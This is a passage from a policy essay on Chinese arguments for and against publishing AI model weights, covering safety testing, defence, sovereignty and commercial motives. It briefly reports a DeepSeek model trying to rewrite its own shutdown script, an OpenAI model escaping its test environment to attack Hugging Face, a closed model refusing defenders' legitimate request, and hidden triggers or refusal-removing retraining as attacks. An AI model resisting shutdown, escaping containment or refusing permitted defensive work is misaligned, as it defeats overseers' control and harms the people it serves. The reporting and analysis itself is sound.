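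Duties that last for a model's whole life are a further difficulty for both groups. If a law required laboratories to monitor downloaded copies or switch them off in an emergency, every open release would breach it, so the law would in effect ban open release without anyone having openly proposed a ban. Drafters who want to keep open source would have to specify which duties end at release and which continue. The continuing duties would have to be ones a publisher can carry out, such as collecting reports of misuse, warning users and retesting old weights as new methods appear. According to the newsletter, Liao and Zhang propose a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI. Such a centre could take over some of this work, since a public body can track a model's spread across many companies' products better than one laboratory can.

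## The industry argument that openness makes AI safer

Many people in the Chinese AI industry say that publishing model weights makes AI safer, rather than trading safety for growth. DeepSeek gave one of the fullest lists of reasons in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026), the company believes that open weights speed up research, drive economic innovation, let outsiders examine a model and check its behaviour, and let users keep data under local control. It also believes that they give defenders adaptable tools, which complement closed systems and make people less dependent on any single point of failure.

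Research and economic growth may be good reasons to publish a model, but they don't make it safer. The other benefits affect safety in different ways, and one can exist without another. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps patients' records away from the developer, even if nobody ever finds a fault in the model.

DeepSeek's list, as Cheng reports it, leaves out the very popular claim that people fix faults sooner in open models. A former diplomat made the best-known Chinese version of this claim.

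### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain and vice minister of foreign affairs, is now at Tsinghua University. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, she and Bengio sat on a panel at a side event of the international AI summit in Paris. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for his "very, very long" safety report. She hadn't finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages.

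Fu argued that building on open source was the most effective way to make sure AI did no harm, because it gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that the lack of transparency among the giants "makes people nervous". Bengio disagreed, saying that open source also left the technology open to misuse by criminals. But he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

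Her own university's account is more guarded. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she attributes the view to China's academics and companies, and says that open source helps people find and deal with vulnerabilities promptly "despite its risks". She repeated the point later that month in an article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), but gave no example of a fault found and fixed this way.

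Fu was mostly talking about people who look for faults in a model, and Bengio about people who use it to do harm, so both could be right. Fu claimed that faults in an open model are easier to spot and to solve, but Bengio agreed only that they are easier to spot.

### What outsiders can test

Outside testers don't always need a model's weights. They can test a hosted model quite well by sending it questions and reading the answers. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

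Open weights allow more kinds of tests than a hosted model does. A researcher who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters, retrain it to see how easily its refusals disappear, and record what happens inside it as it runs. The researcher also knows that the model has not changed between tests. A company can change a hosted model overnight, which makes it hard for a second laboratory to check the first laboratory's results. It can also close the account of a tester who sends alarming requests.

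In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology policy, says that evaluating a frontier model takes far more than prompting a public API. Researchers also need its internal architecture, records of its internal activity, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Published weights provide the first two, but usually not the checkpoints. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but he sees little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before launch. Once a company publishes its weights, evaluators can study the model's internals without that authority.

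Having more people test a model also helps find faults. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 questions (an invented rate), and the company tries 5,000 different questions before release. If the questions are independent, the company's chance of seeing the fault is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If outsiders then try 100,000 questions, somebody will almost certainly see it. This works for faults that turn up by chance, but not for a fault that appears only after a secret phrase, because random questions would practically never include the phrase. These outsiders may also include criminals, who have no reason to report what they find.

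Outsiders have found faults in Chinese open models. Concordia AI, for example, discovered that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. DeepSeek had asked Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4-Pro independently, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. DeepSeek published its risk policy eight days later, and ChinaTechNews notes that the policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek evidently takes the evaluator seriously, though the timing doesn't prove that the test changed anything at the company.

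This example supports outside testing more than it supports open weights. A company with a closed model can also hire an evaluator and switch off its filters for the test, as American companies have done for government testers. Open weights let a sceptical laboratory repeat such a test without DeepSeek's permission and check the findings of the company and its chosen evaluator.

Outsiders also learn less about how a company made an open model than the word "open" suggests. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a Chinese policy brief, says that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued a standard for AI in October 2024 that requires transparency about training data. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek says that it aims to promote access to technology "through openness, transparency, and security". But Stanford CRFM's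 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. DeepSeek had said that it used public web pages, e-books and licensed data, but it described how it gathered the free material only as "technical methods".

This gap matters for safety because some faults come from the training data. If a model can provide too much information about pathogens, an outsider with the weights can discover this by testing it, but cannot see which documents the information came from or check whether the company removed them from the next version's training data. DeepSeek now promises a model card with every general-purpose release. According to Cheng, the card will describe the training data and summarise the test results and the reasons for releasing the model. A company that sells only hosted access could publish the same card.

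### The comparison with open-source software

The argument that openness leads to faster repairs usually comes from open-source software, where programmers around the world read the code and one of them notices a mistake and sends in a correction. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, made a version of this argument in March 2025. Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation* quotes him as saying that engineers, professors and doctoral students everywhere would help improve DeepSeek's technology, in what he called a "biological big bang".

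Model weights differ from source code in ways that weaken the comparison:

| | Open-source program | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read how it works? | Yes, line by line | No, they see only unlabelled numbers | No |
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes | Yes, without the company's filters | Yes, but usually with the filters on |
| Who can repair it? | Anyone who can write the correction | Anyone who can retrain it | The company |
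| What happens to faulty copies? | They stay faulty until users update | They stay faulty until users replace them | The company replaces its own copy |

A mistake in a program is often in one place, such as a line that checks whether a number is less than ten when it should check for ten or less, and other people can read the correction and agree that it is right. A model like Kimi K3 has no single line that a developer could edit to stop it helping with break-ins. The developer has to train it on more examples, which changes a great many numbers at once. Nobody can read those changes and confirm that they did only what the developer intended, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Even then, the correction may have made the model worse at something nobody thought to test.

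Fixes are also harder to spread to copies of a model than to ordinary software. If a program uses a faulty library (a package of code that many programs share), its maintainers can often install the corrected library without changing their own code. But if a law firm has fine-tuned a model on contracts and the developer releases a corrected version, the firm usually has to repeat its training and testing on the new model. Many programs also update themselves, which downloaded weights don't do. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba conceded much of this in Wuzhen.

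Making code readable doesn't guarantee that it is secure, either. Webster mentions that Anthropic used Mythos, a closed model, to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code anyone can read and whose developers are known for their attention to security. The flaws had survived years of public scrutiny, but once they were found, the developers could write a correction and everyone could check it.

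So the claim about faster repairs is true in a narrower form. People can repair an open model without waiting for the developer, and they can fix things that the developer doesn't regard as faults. Webster notes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built into the weights. A foreign newspaper could retrain such a model to discuss subjects the model avoids, but a customer of the hosted version has to accept the company's choices. Much the same technique could remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

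The World Internet Conference (2026), which holds the Wuzhen meetings, goes further. In an April 2026 report based on more than 10,000 survey responses, it calls open-source communities the premier arena for the safety governance of AI. A survey can show that many people work in these communities, but not how many faults they fixed or how long it took. Better evidence would be a list of faults in open and closed models, with the date each was found and the share of users still running the faulty version three months later.

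DeepSeek's new policy includes a modest substitute for a repair system. After a release, the company will follow public reports and research about the model and accept reports of problems through a published contact address. That should help it find faults and may improve the next model.

### Data on the user's own machines

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, it said the release would lower barriers, encourage innovation and give users more privacy (Caixin Global, 2026). The privacy claim is the easiest of the industry's claims to verify, because users can run the model on a machine with no outside connection, which sends nothing to Moonshot. Chinese government bodies value locally held weights for similar reasons.

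Most people who use an open model will not get this benefit, because they use the developer's app or rent access from a hosting company. Open weights still let them choose which company to trust with their data, which can be useful. A German manufacturer, for example, might be unwilling to send its designs to a server in China but happy to use the same model on a server in Frankfurt. Kimi K3 needs so much memory that running it in-house for complete privacy is realistic mainly for large organisations, though a doctor's office could run a smaller model.

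Data kept on a company's own servers can still leak. A model can show an employee a document meant only for the directors, or an agent with access to email can send it to a stranger. In March 2025 Zhou Hongyi listed unauthorised access to information among the main safety problems of AI models, and proposed using other models to control what each one could reach. He has since become more worried about agents. Caijing reported in September 2026 that he had warned of a new internal attack surface once companies give agents tools and permissions. These dangers exist with both open and closed models, and a company that hosts its own model also has to protect the model itself. A bank may do this better than its AI supplier would, but a small clinic probably won't.

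Privacy also has a drawback for safety, since it contributes to the loss of oversight that worried Gu Lingyun. A company that promises customers complete privacy on their own machines can't also promise to detect misuse there.

### Tools for defenders

An incident in July 2026 gives the defence argument some support. An OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, writes in the report by Graylin and colleagues that the defenders asked a closed American model for help and it refused. They then used Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2.

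A company may refuse requests to analyse attack code because they look much the same whether they come from the victim or the attacker. Somebody who holds the weights can train the model to do this work before an attack, instead of trying to get past a filter during one. DeepSeek probably means something like this when it writes of defences that people can adapt.

But attackers can adapt the model too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter arguing that open models are vital for security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with much of it but that open weights do not inherently make security easier. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 132 within days, including OpenAI and Google, according to Caixin Global. The argument's popularity in the industry doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more.

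The answer depends partly on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders would find a software flaw after *d* days and need another *f* days to repair it, while attackers would find it after *a* days. The defenders are in time if *d* + *f* is less than *a*. In an invented example where *d* is 200, *f* is 60 and *a* is 300, the repair is ready on day 260, 40 days before the attackers would find the flaw.

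Now somebody publishes a model that lets both sides find flaws ten times as fast. The defenders find this one on day 20 and repair it by day 80, but the attackers find it on day 30 and have 50 days to use it. The defenders were safe before and are now exposed, even though both sides gained equally, because repairs still take as long. If the defenders receive the model 60 days before everyone else, they finish the repair on day 80 and the attackers don't find the flaw until day 90. Even without a head start, the defenders would benefit from a model that also sped up repairs, or from software makers installing corrections more quickly.

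Zhou Hongyi said in September that AI finds flaws a hundred times faster than before and at a thousandth of the cost. In June, his company, 360, launched an automated defence system and a tool for finding flaws, which it presents as a Chinese counterpart to Mythos. According to a company text in Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), 360 offered both first to important Chinese technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou compared this with the way Anthropic's partners used Mythos to protect American infrastructure.

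So a prominent supporter of open source chose to give selected defenders a head start when his company had a powerful security tool. Part of the reason may be commercial, since 360 sells security products. 360 also built the tools on its own base model, so they aren't evidence that other companies' published weights helped. According to 360, the flaw-finding tool had found 3,432 flaws by June, of which regulators had confirmed 105, and more than 10,000 by September. Even if many of these are minor, somebody has to check and repair the rest, which is the slow part in the example above.

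Unlike open release, selective access requires somebody to choose who gets the model. A ministry in a small country or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be chosen. The defenders in the Hugging Face incident also needed help at once. The best compromise would probably give a wide range of defenders early access and publish the weights later, if at all. This head start matters less for models well behind what attackers already have, so the case for releasing their weights to everyone is stronger.

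Zhou no longer seems to expect openness to solve the problem. In March 2025 he predicted that open source would triumph over closed systems and said that "not developing AI is the greatest insecurity". By October 2026 he was telling TMTPost, in *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), that losing control of AI was certain and unavoidable. The two statements are compatible, but if the later one is right, defenders have much more work to do.

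### Depending on one provider

A business that uses a closed model depends on the company behind it, which can raise prices, withdraw the model, refuse certain customers or run out of computing capacity. According to Cheung and Wang, the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that switching from a foreign closed model to a Chinese one keeps data in China and allows oversight, but still leaves users with a supplier that can cut them off.

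Users of Kimi K3 saw a mild version of this in July. Demand after the launch exceeded Moonshot's computing power, and the company had to stop accepting new subscriptions for a time. New customers could only wait while Moonshot was the only supplier. After it published the weights, anyone with suitable machines could run the model or sell access to it.

Being able to switch between hosting companies can make service much more reliable. Suppose two companies offer the same model, and each is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the other. A customer who uses only one loses about 88 hours of service a year, while a customer who can switch between them loses about 53 minutes, because both are down at once only 0.01% of the time.

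However, both companies are running the same model. If it writes insecure code or misreads a common medical abbreviation, it does so at both, and switching from one to the other won't help. Although open weights make people less dependent on a provider, they can make them more dependent on a model. Qwen has the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, so a fault in an original Qwen model could appear in thousands of products whose buyers have never heard of Qwen. Protection against such faults comes from using models that different companies trained separately, some of which can be closed. DeepSeek allows for this mix by describing open models as a complement to closed systems.

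Licences can also bring back some of the dependence on the developer. Webster reports that Moonshot and then Alibaba have asked outside companies that host their newest models for a share of the revenue. That is a reasonable way to pay for research, but the hosting companies then have a business relationship with the developer that a dispute could disrupt. A customer who holds the weights is still better off than one who doesn't, because the model keeps working during the dispute.

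Zhou Hongyi has lately been giving companies similar advice. In October, after DeepSeek published the software it uses internally to run its models, he said businesses should keep control of their own competitiveness and build agents that truly understand their work, according to Sina's *周鸿祎：DeepSeek开源说明AI进入主权之争* (2026). This is good business advice and makes a company more resilient, but it doesn't make the model less likely to help a criminal.

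### What companies gain from openness

Zhipu's leaders changed their minds about open release after DeepSeek's R1, and Zhipu product director Li Zixuan has openly given commercial reasons for it. He said that open release brings a company both fame and API revenue. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, he said: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because there "people just don't accept your API".

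His second reason is that American customers who don't trust a server run by a Chinese company may accept the same model on their own machines, where they control the data. Here the commercial motive coincides with a safety benefit, since Zhipu gains customers it could not otherwise have had and their data stays private.

Alvin Wang Graylin found at WAIC that text models earn little inside China, so foreign demand has become these companies' main source of growth. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million by June, according to Caixin Global, and the company was reportedly exploring a Hong Kong stock market listing and a funding round that could value it at more than $30 billion. Openness also helps companies that are short of chips, since customers can run the model on other providers' computers. It can also make a model an industry reference point. Moonshot's founder,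 Yang Zhilin, said in March that hardware makers often have to use open models to prove their products have improved, as reported in GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026).

Companies with other ways to reach customers have not always released their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, published the weights of most Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. Alibaba then offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through the API as well, but later published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max.

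Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that Alibaba took a more closed approach to some models for business reasons, not technical or political ones. If they are right, safety concerns were not why Alibaba closed its best models, and ByteDance's choice is also weak evidence about safety. Likewise, Alibaba's return to open weights doesn't show that its engineers had found the new model safe.

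None of this refutes the industry's argument, because a company can profit from a claim that is true. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. A motive is a reason to check a claim, and it matters most where outsiders can't check. Anyone can verify that a model runs offline, but only the company knows which worrying test results it saw before it decided to publish.

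Commercial pressure also affects how much testing laboratories do. Graylin writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules rather than a research priority. Several people told him that a shortage of computing power makes laboratories more likely to cut corners. Outside volunteers can do some of the missing testing after release, but most have even less computing power than the laboratories. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Yicai reporter Liu Xiaojie (2026) doubts whether companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when these conflict with profit. DeepSeek may face less of this pressure than its rivals because, according to Graylin, it is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

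The same pressure could reduce the benefits of openness in future. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese companies were trying various ways to make money from open models, with uncertain long-term prospects. If these fail, more companies may follow ByteDance and keep their next models closed. Hospitals and hosting companies could keep using the weights they already have, because developers can't take them back.

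## The argument that holding the weights protects national security

Nobody can take published weights back, which worries safety scientists but protects anyone who has downloaded them. Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, writes in *AI开权与闭源* (2026) that publishing weights benefits the user while the publisher gives up control, and that no later decision by the company or any government affects the user's copy. He thinks a hospital, bank or government department cares less about a few points on a leaderboard than about where its data goes and whether somebody could ban its model.

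Some Chinese legal scholars make a national security argument for open weights. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang Huibin, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei argue that open weights give China a way to spread its technology, defend its security and sovereignty, and gain an advantage from the way foreign laws are written.

### Three tests for a ministry's model

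According to Cheung and Wang, Zhang Huibin and Xu compare models on whether data leaves, whether anyone can audit the system and whether the supplier can cut it off. A foreign closed model fails all three tests, and a Chinese closed model fails only the last. A ministry that wants a model to summarise confidential reports can run it offline if it holds the weights, and can also test and fine-tune it on classified material.

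The first two rows below follow their comparison, and the others apply the same tests to further cases.

| What the ministry uses | Does data leave? | Can it audit the system? | Can the supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model | Yes, it leaves China | No | Yes |
| Chinese closed model | It leaves the ministry but stays in China | Yes, if the company cooperates | Yes |
| Chinese weights, delivered privately | No | Yes, by testing | No |
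| Chinese weights, published | No | Yes, by testing | No |
| Foreign weights, published | No | Yes, by testing | No |

The data test reflects a real danger. In January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers, and it would have had none to hand over if the users had run a model on their own machines.

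Recent events also support the cut-off test. Zhang Zheng recalls that a ban kept Anthropic's Fable off the market from three days after its release in June 2026 until 1 July. A domestic supplier can also fail its customers. In July, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face's American defenders. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and analysed more than 10,000 attack logs within hours, according to Yuyuan Tantian.

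A Chinese ministry is in a stronger position than Hugging Face was, because the government can order a Chinese company to keep a service running. The third test therefore matters more to a private bank than to the army, unless a war or a cyberattack disables the supplier's data centre.

The audit test is harder to pass than the table suggests. Holding the weights lets the ministry run any test it likes, but nobody can inspect the weights and confirm that they contain nothing harmful. Li Qiang, writing in the Tsinghua collection on AI misuse, lists planting hidden triggers in a model's parameters as one way to attack an AI system. The risk of such triggers is a good reason for a ministry to prefer a domestic model. An American open-weight model such as Meta's Llama would do just as well on the other two tests.

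A ministry that holds a model's weights still depends on others. Its supplier can't disable the model but can stop releasing new ones, and a model that never changes soon falls behind. The ministry also needs chips to run the model, and production of Chinese chips is limited. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

### Infrastructure that bears on sovereignty

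Gu Lingyun told the Supreme People's Court's roundtable that open weights in China are "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" (具有主权意涵的数字基础设施), in Cheung and Wang's translation. On this view, a model that hospitals, banks and ministries all use resembles a power grid, and a state has reason to care who can switch it off. Gu also warned the roundtable of the danger that nobody can recall published weights, but values the independence this gives users.

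Other Chinese writers use "infrastructure" and "sovereignty" differently. *Some thoughts on artificial intelligence models and open source* (2025) also calls for large language models to become infrastructure, but of a kind that the whole world shares and maintains. Liu Zhiyang and colleagues (2025), in *大模型经济*, define sovereignty more broadly than Gu does, dividing it into technological, economic and cultural kinds.

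Guangfei Yang of Dalian University of Technology argues that openness is compatible with "cyber sovereignty", China's doctrine that a state should control the internet within its borders. Yang concludes that openness serves the state's goals, including technological self-reliance and control over applications and data. A government can let a model's weights circulate freely and still regulate the apps that run on them.

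### Why publish weights that the state could keep?

The table's third row is a problem for the argument because a Chinese company could protect ministries, banks and the army equally well by giving them its weights under contract, without publishing them. Small firms and universities might not get such a contract, so publication does spread the benefit within China. But to show that worldwide release makes the state safer, its supporters need to explain what it adds to the security that contracts could provide.

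One answer to this argument is that publishing the weights lets any Chinese chip maker adjust its hardware and software to run the model well, without asking the developer. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Publication probably helps small chip designers more than it helps Huawei, since DeepSeek could send Huawei the weights directly. Nvidia's engineers can also tune their own chips for the same model. Zhang Zheng thinks the CUDA advantage will disappear anyway, because only a small part of AI software has to be written specifically for CUDA and AI will soon be able to adapt that part to other chips.

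Zhang Huibin and Xu also expect publication to offset China's shortage of computing power through what they call "intellectual spillover" (智力溢出), in which developers abroad improve the models with their own time and computers. China could use the help, since by Cheung and Wang's figures America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences similarly expects the open-source community to activate a global innovation network.

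Many developers build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But this count doesn't measure how much Alibaba gets back. In a 2024 article on open-source licences, Gu wrote that open-source communities govern themselves through reciprocity. The MIT License on models such as DeepSeek-R1 doesn't require anyone to share improvements, so an American company can fine-tune such a model and sell the result without telling the original developer anything.

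The developer also cannot see how people use the model. Zhang Zheng considers this a structural weakness of open weights, because companies that host their models learn from real tasks and from users' ratings of the answers. His example is Alibaba, which trained Qwen3-Coder by running 20,000 parallel environments in which the model wrote and tested code. He considers this clever but compares it to a clean examination hall without any real candidates. The same privacy that protects a Chinese ministry prevents the Chinese developer from learning from customers abroad. The spillover therefore exists but is smaller than one might infer from the download figures, and it comes mainly from people who choose to publish their work.

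### A gap in American law

The third answer is that American law has no means of restricting weights that are already public. In January 2025 the US government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required export licences for the weights of certain advanced models. It covered only closed weights. The Chinese think tank CCID's translation also made this clear. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

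Zhang Huibin and Xu point out that American law still treats uploading a model to a site such as Hugging Face as publication. Otherwise, a licensing rule could interfere with downloads from Hugging Face's servers, because it is an American company. In Cheung and Wang's translation, Zhang Huibin and Xu call Chinese open models a "source of technological spillover that the American regulatory system finds hard to block".

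Washington has since looked for other tools. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration has suggested a ban on Chinese open-weight models and that American technology companies oppose the ban. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and bills on distillation that both houses of Congress are advancing. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3, the US treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Zhang Zheng doubts the accusation, because Kimi K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable returned to the market.

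A ban could keep American companies from using Chinese models, and sanctions could make it risky for Hugging Face to host them. Neither would delete the copies people already have or bind a company in Indonesia. Zhang Huibin and Xu are therefore still right that published weights are hard to block, though their article came out just before talk of a ban grew louder. In *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议*, Long Yuntao and colleagues (2025) note a related weakness, that Chinese open source itself depends on foreign platforms, software frameworks and licences.

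The gap in American law explains why Chinese models can spread so easily, but whether their spread makes China safer depends on what China gains when people abroad use them.

### Do free models carry Chinese standards abroad?

Zhang Huibin answers that powerful open models bring influence over rules. He describes these models as a "digital public good" and expects the countries that use them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this approach "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and thinks it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

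The technical half of the claim is plausible. A developer who builds an app on Qwen gets used to the way Qwen formats conversations and calls other programs, and switching to another model later takes time and money. If enough developers build on Qwen, other companies may copy its format. Even in Singapore, a rich country with a choice of suppliers, the national AI programme has built a model on Qwen.

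Releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread China's governance norms. The weights contain some of the developer's choices about what the model should say, but recipients can change those by retraining it, and the weights don't contain China's filing rules or security assessments. *中国开源人工智能大模型对弥合全球数字鸿沟的贡献及风险应对* (2026), a Chinese study of open models and the digital divide, predicts problems abroad from conflicts over data sovereignty, incompatible licences and fragmented rules. It recommends international cooperation and a limited alignment of domestic and international law, which would be largely unnecessary if other countries readily accepted Chinese norms.

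The sovereignty argument also applies to foreign users of Chinese models. If holding the weights frees a Chinese bank from dependence on its supplier, it equally frees a Brazilian bank from dependence on China. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* reports that Beijing promises developing countries this control over their own digital infrastructure. The more fully China keeps that promise, the less leverage it gets from the weights alone.

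Any lasting dependence is more likely to come from what China sells along with the model. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that Chinese AI exports often come bundled with other deals, and that Chinese-built data centres, cloud services and 5G networks provide existing infrastructure for the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's earlier telecoms strategy. A country that rents Chinese servers and relies on Chinese engineers may well adopt Chinese standards, but it might have done so without the free model.

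### Rivals, criminals and lost know-how

Nvidia's chief executive wrote that open models strengthen security, speed up diffusion and make sovereignty possible. Zhang Zheng agreed with the last two claims but thought open models probably weaken security. He pointed out that an open model in malicious hands has no kill switch, and compared the problem to gun control, where past a certain point safety depends on laws, registration and accountability.

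Once a Chinese model's weights are public, a foreign army or a criminal group with enough hardware can download the model, run it offline and fine-tune it on secret data. China can neither see that data nor cut off access. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao argues that states used to have an advantage over terrorists in intelligence and operations, and that open language models have changed this. Attacks are getting cheaper while defence gets more expensive, because governments have to monitor large amounts of generated material in many languages.

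How much this hurts China in particular is less certain. Webster says China was already very vulnerable to foreign sabotage and espionage, so a better open model changes the form of the danger more than it creates a new one. He also doubts that open models will help dissidents organise against the Communist Party, because reaching many people in China requires using platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. A state can tolerate both dangers for some time, but neither is a reason to release the weights.

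Publishing weights also gives away know-how. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, told China Daily in March 2026 that a company that opens its weights is really giving others the computing power, and even the electricity, that went into them. He meant this as praise for China's contribution to the world, but a security official could also see it as a subsidy to China's competitors.

Some Western laboratories already use Chinese models to teach their own and to generate training data, according to Sequoia Capital, which gives the example of Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Zhang Zheng adds that closed laboratories could distil a good open model without outsiders knowing. American officials once had the same worry about American models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US government report, warned that available weights could help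 "countries of concern" build stronger AI industries.

Publishing a model's weights discloses its design, though the training data and most of the training process stay private. An efficient design may be worth more to a rival with more chips. Liang estimates that China has 5% of American computing power, or 5 units to America's 100. If a Chinese company publishes a design that halves the computing power needed for a given result, China can do as much as it previously could with 10 units, and the United States as much as it could with 200. The ratio is unchanged, but the absolute gap grows from 95 to 190. If the company keeps the design secret, the gap shrinks to 90.

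This example assumes that American laboratories hadn't already found the same improvement. If they are ahead, they often will have, so the leak does China little harm while its companies are behind, and more in any area where they lead. Chinese officials have begun to worry about leaks of AI technology, and at the commerce ministry's meetings with companies, some raised the idea of treating such leaks as an offence under the National Security Law.

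## How DeepSeek's success changed what could be said

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025 and became a source of national pride within weeks. Singer and colleagues report that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi. Over the following year, Chinese experts may have found it harder to criticise open release, because they would seem to be disparaging the company that had just impressed the world. If so, the scarcity of Chinese warnings about releasing weights is poor evidence of what Chinese experts believe.

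Comparing what the same people said before and after R1 helps test whether pride explains any change. The results are mixed. Several companies became much friendlier to open release, mostly for commercial reasons, while people who draft laws and standards became more cautious over the same period.

### Robin Li's case for closed models

Robin Li, founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, was the most prominent Chinese critic of open models before R1. In November 2023, Fortune China reported him telling an industry event in Shenzhen that building one foundation model after another was an enormous waste. He thought the country needed a million AI applications but not a hundred large models. This view suited Baidu, which hoped to be one of the few suppliers, but it wasn't yet an argument against open weights.

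*Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports an internal speech on 11 April 2024 in which Li said open models mattered little because most were small and nobody had verified them on a large scale. He also rejected the comparison with open-source software such as Linux, because users can't see what goes on in a model's parameters. TechNode (2024) quotes him as saying that open models "make little sense" and that "being closed source allows us to make money". He added that only a company that made money could attract computing power and talent.

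Li hadn't changed his mind by September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) summarises another internal speech, in which he said that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost and that the gap between large models would widen.

Li argued that open models were worse and unprofitable. In these reports, he did not say that such models might help someone build a weapon, so the best-known Chinese argument against openness before R1 was about quality and revenue rather than safety.

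Before DeepSeek released R1, other Chinese companies were already divided over open release. Alibaba had been releasing its models openly since 2023, whereas Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Legal scholars were already fairly sympathetic to open source. Both of the unofficial AI laws that scholars drafted in 2024 would have relieved open-source developers of some liability, so their support can't have come from pride in R1.

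Warnings about the safety of open release were harder to find. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. This concern gained standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures took part in Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed a global statement on the risk of human extinction. But these scientists were worried about advanced AI in general, and most still are.

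Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises an essay from December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. It was written by the head of the office of a national security research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities. The essay rejects the idea of developing AI first and governing it later, and calls for measures against its misuse in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also counts developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk.

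There were not many Chinese warnings about published weights in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so the model's success can't have narrowed the debate much by discouraging them.

### Baidu, Zhipu and Alibaba after R1

Baidu's position changed within months. In Dubai on 11 February 2025, Li defended heavy spending on AI (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). It was an awkward time to make that case, because DeepSeek had just become famous for building capable models with fewer resources. In March, Baidu launched a reasoning model, Ernie X1, and made every tier of its chatbot free several weeks ahead of schedule. Fortune (2025) called the launch an apparent bid to regain momentum against rivals like DeepSeek.

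Baidu soon went beyond offering its closed model as a free chatbot and open-sourced Ernie itself in mid-2025. The news digest *Meta unites its AI teams under Superintelligence Labs* described the release as putting competitive pressure on other companies. Baidu's chief executive had said in 2024 that open-source models made little sense, but by April 2026 the company's Ernie team was an invited research partner on a report about the global value of open-source AI by ModelScope, a model-sharing community that Alibaba helped found.

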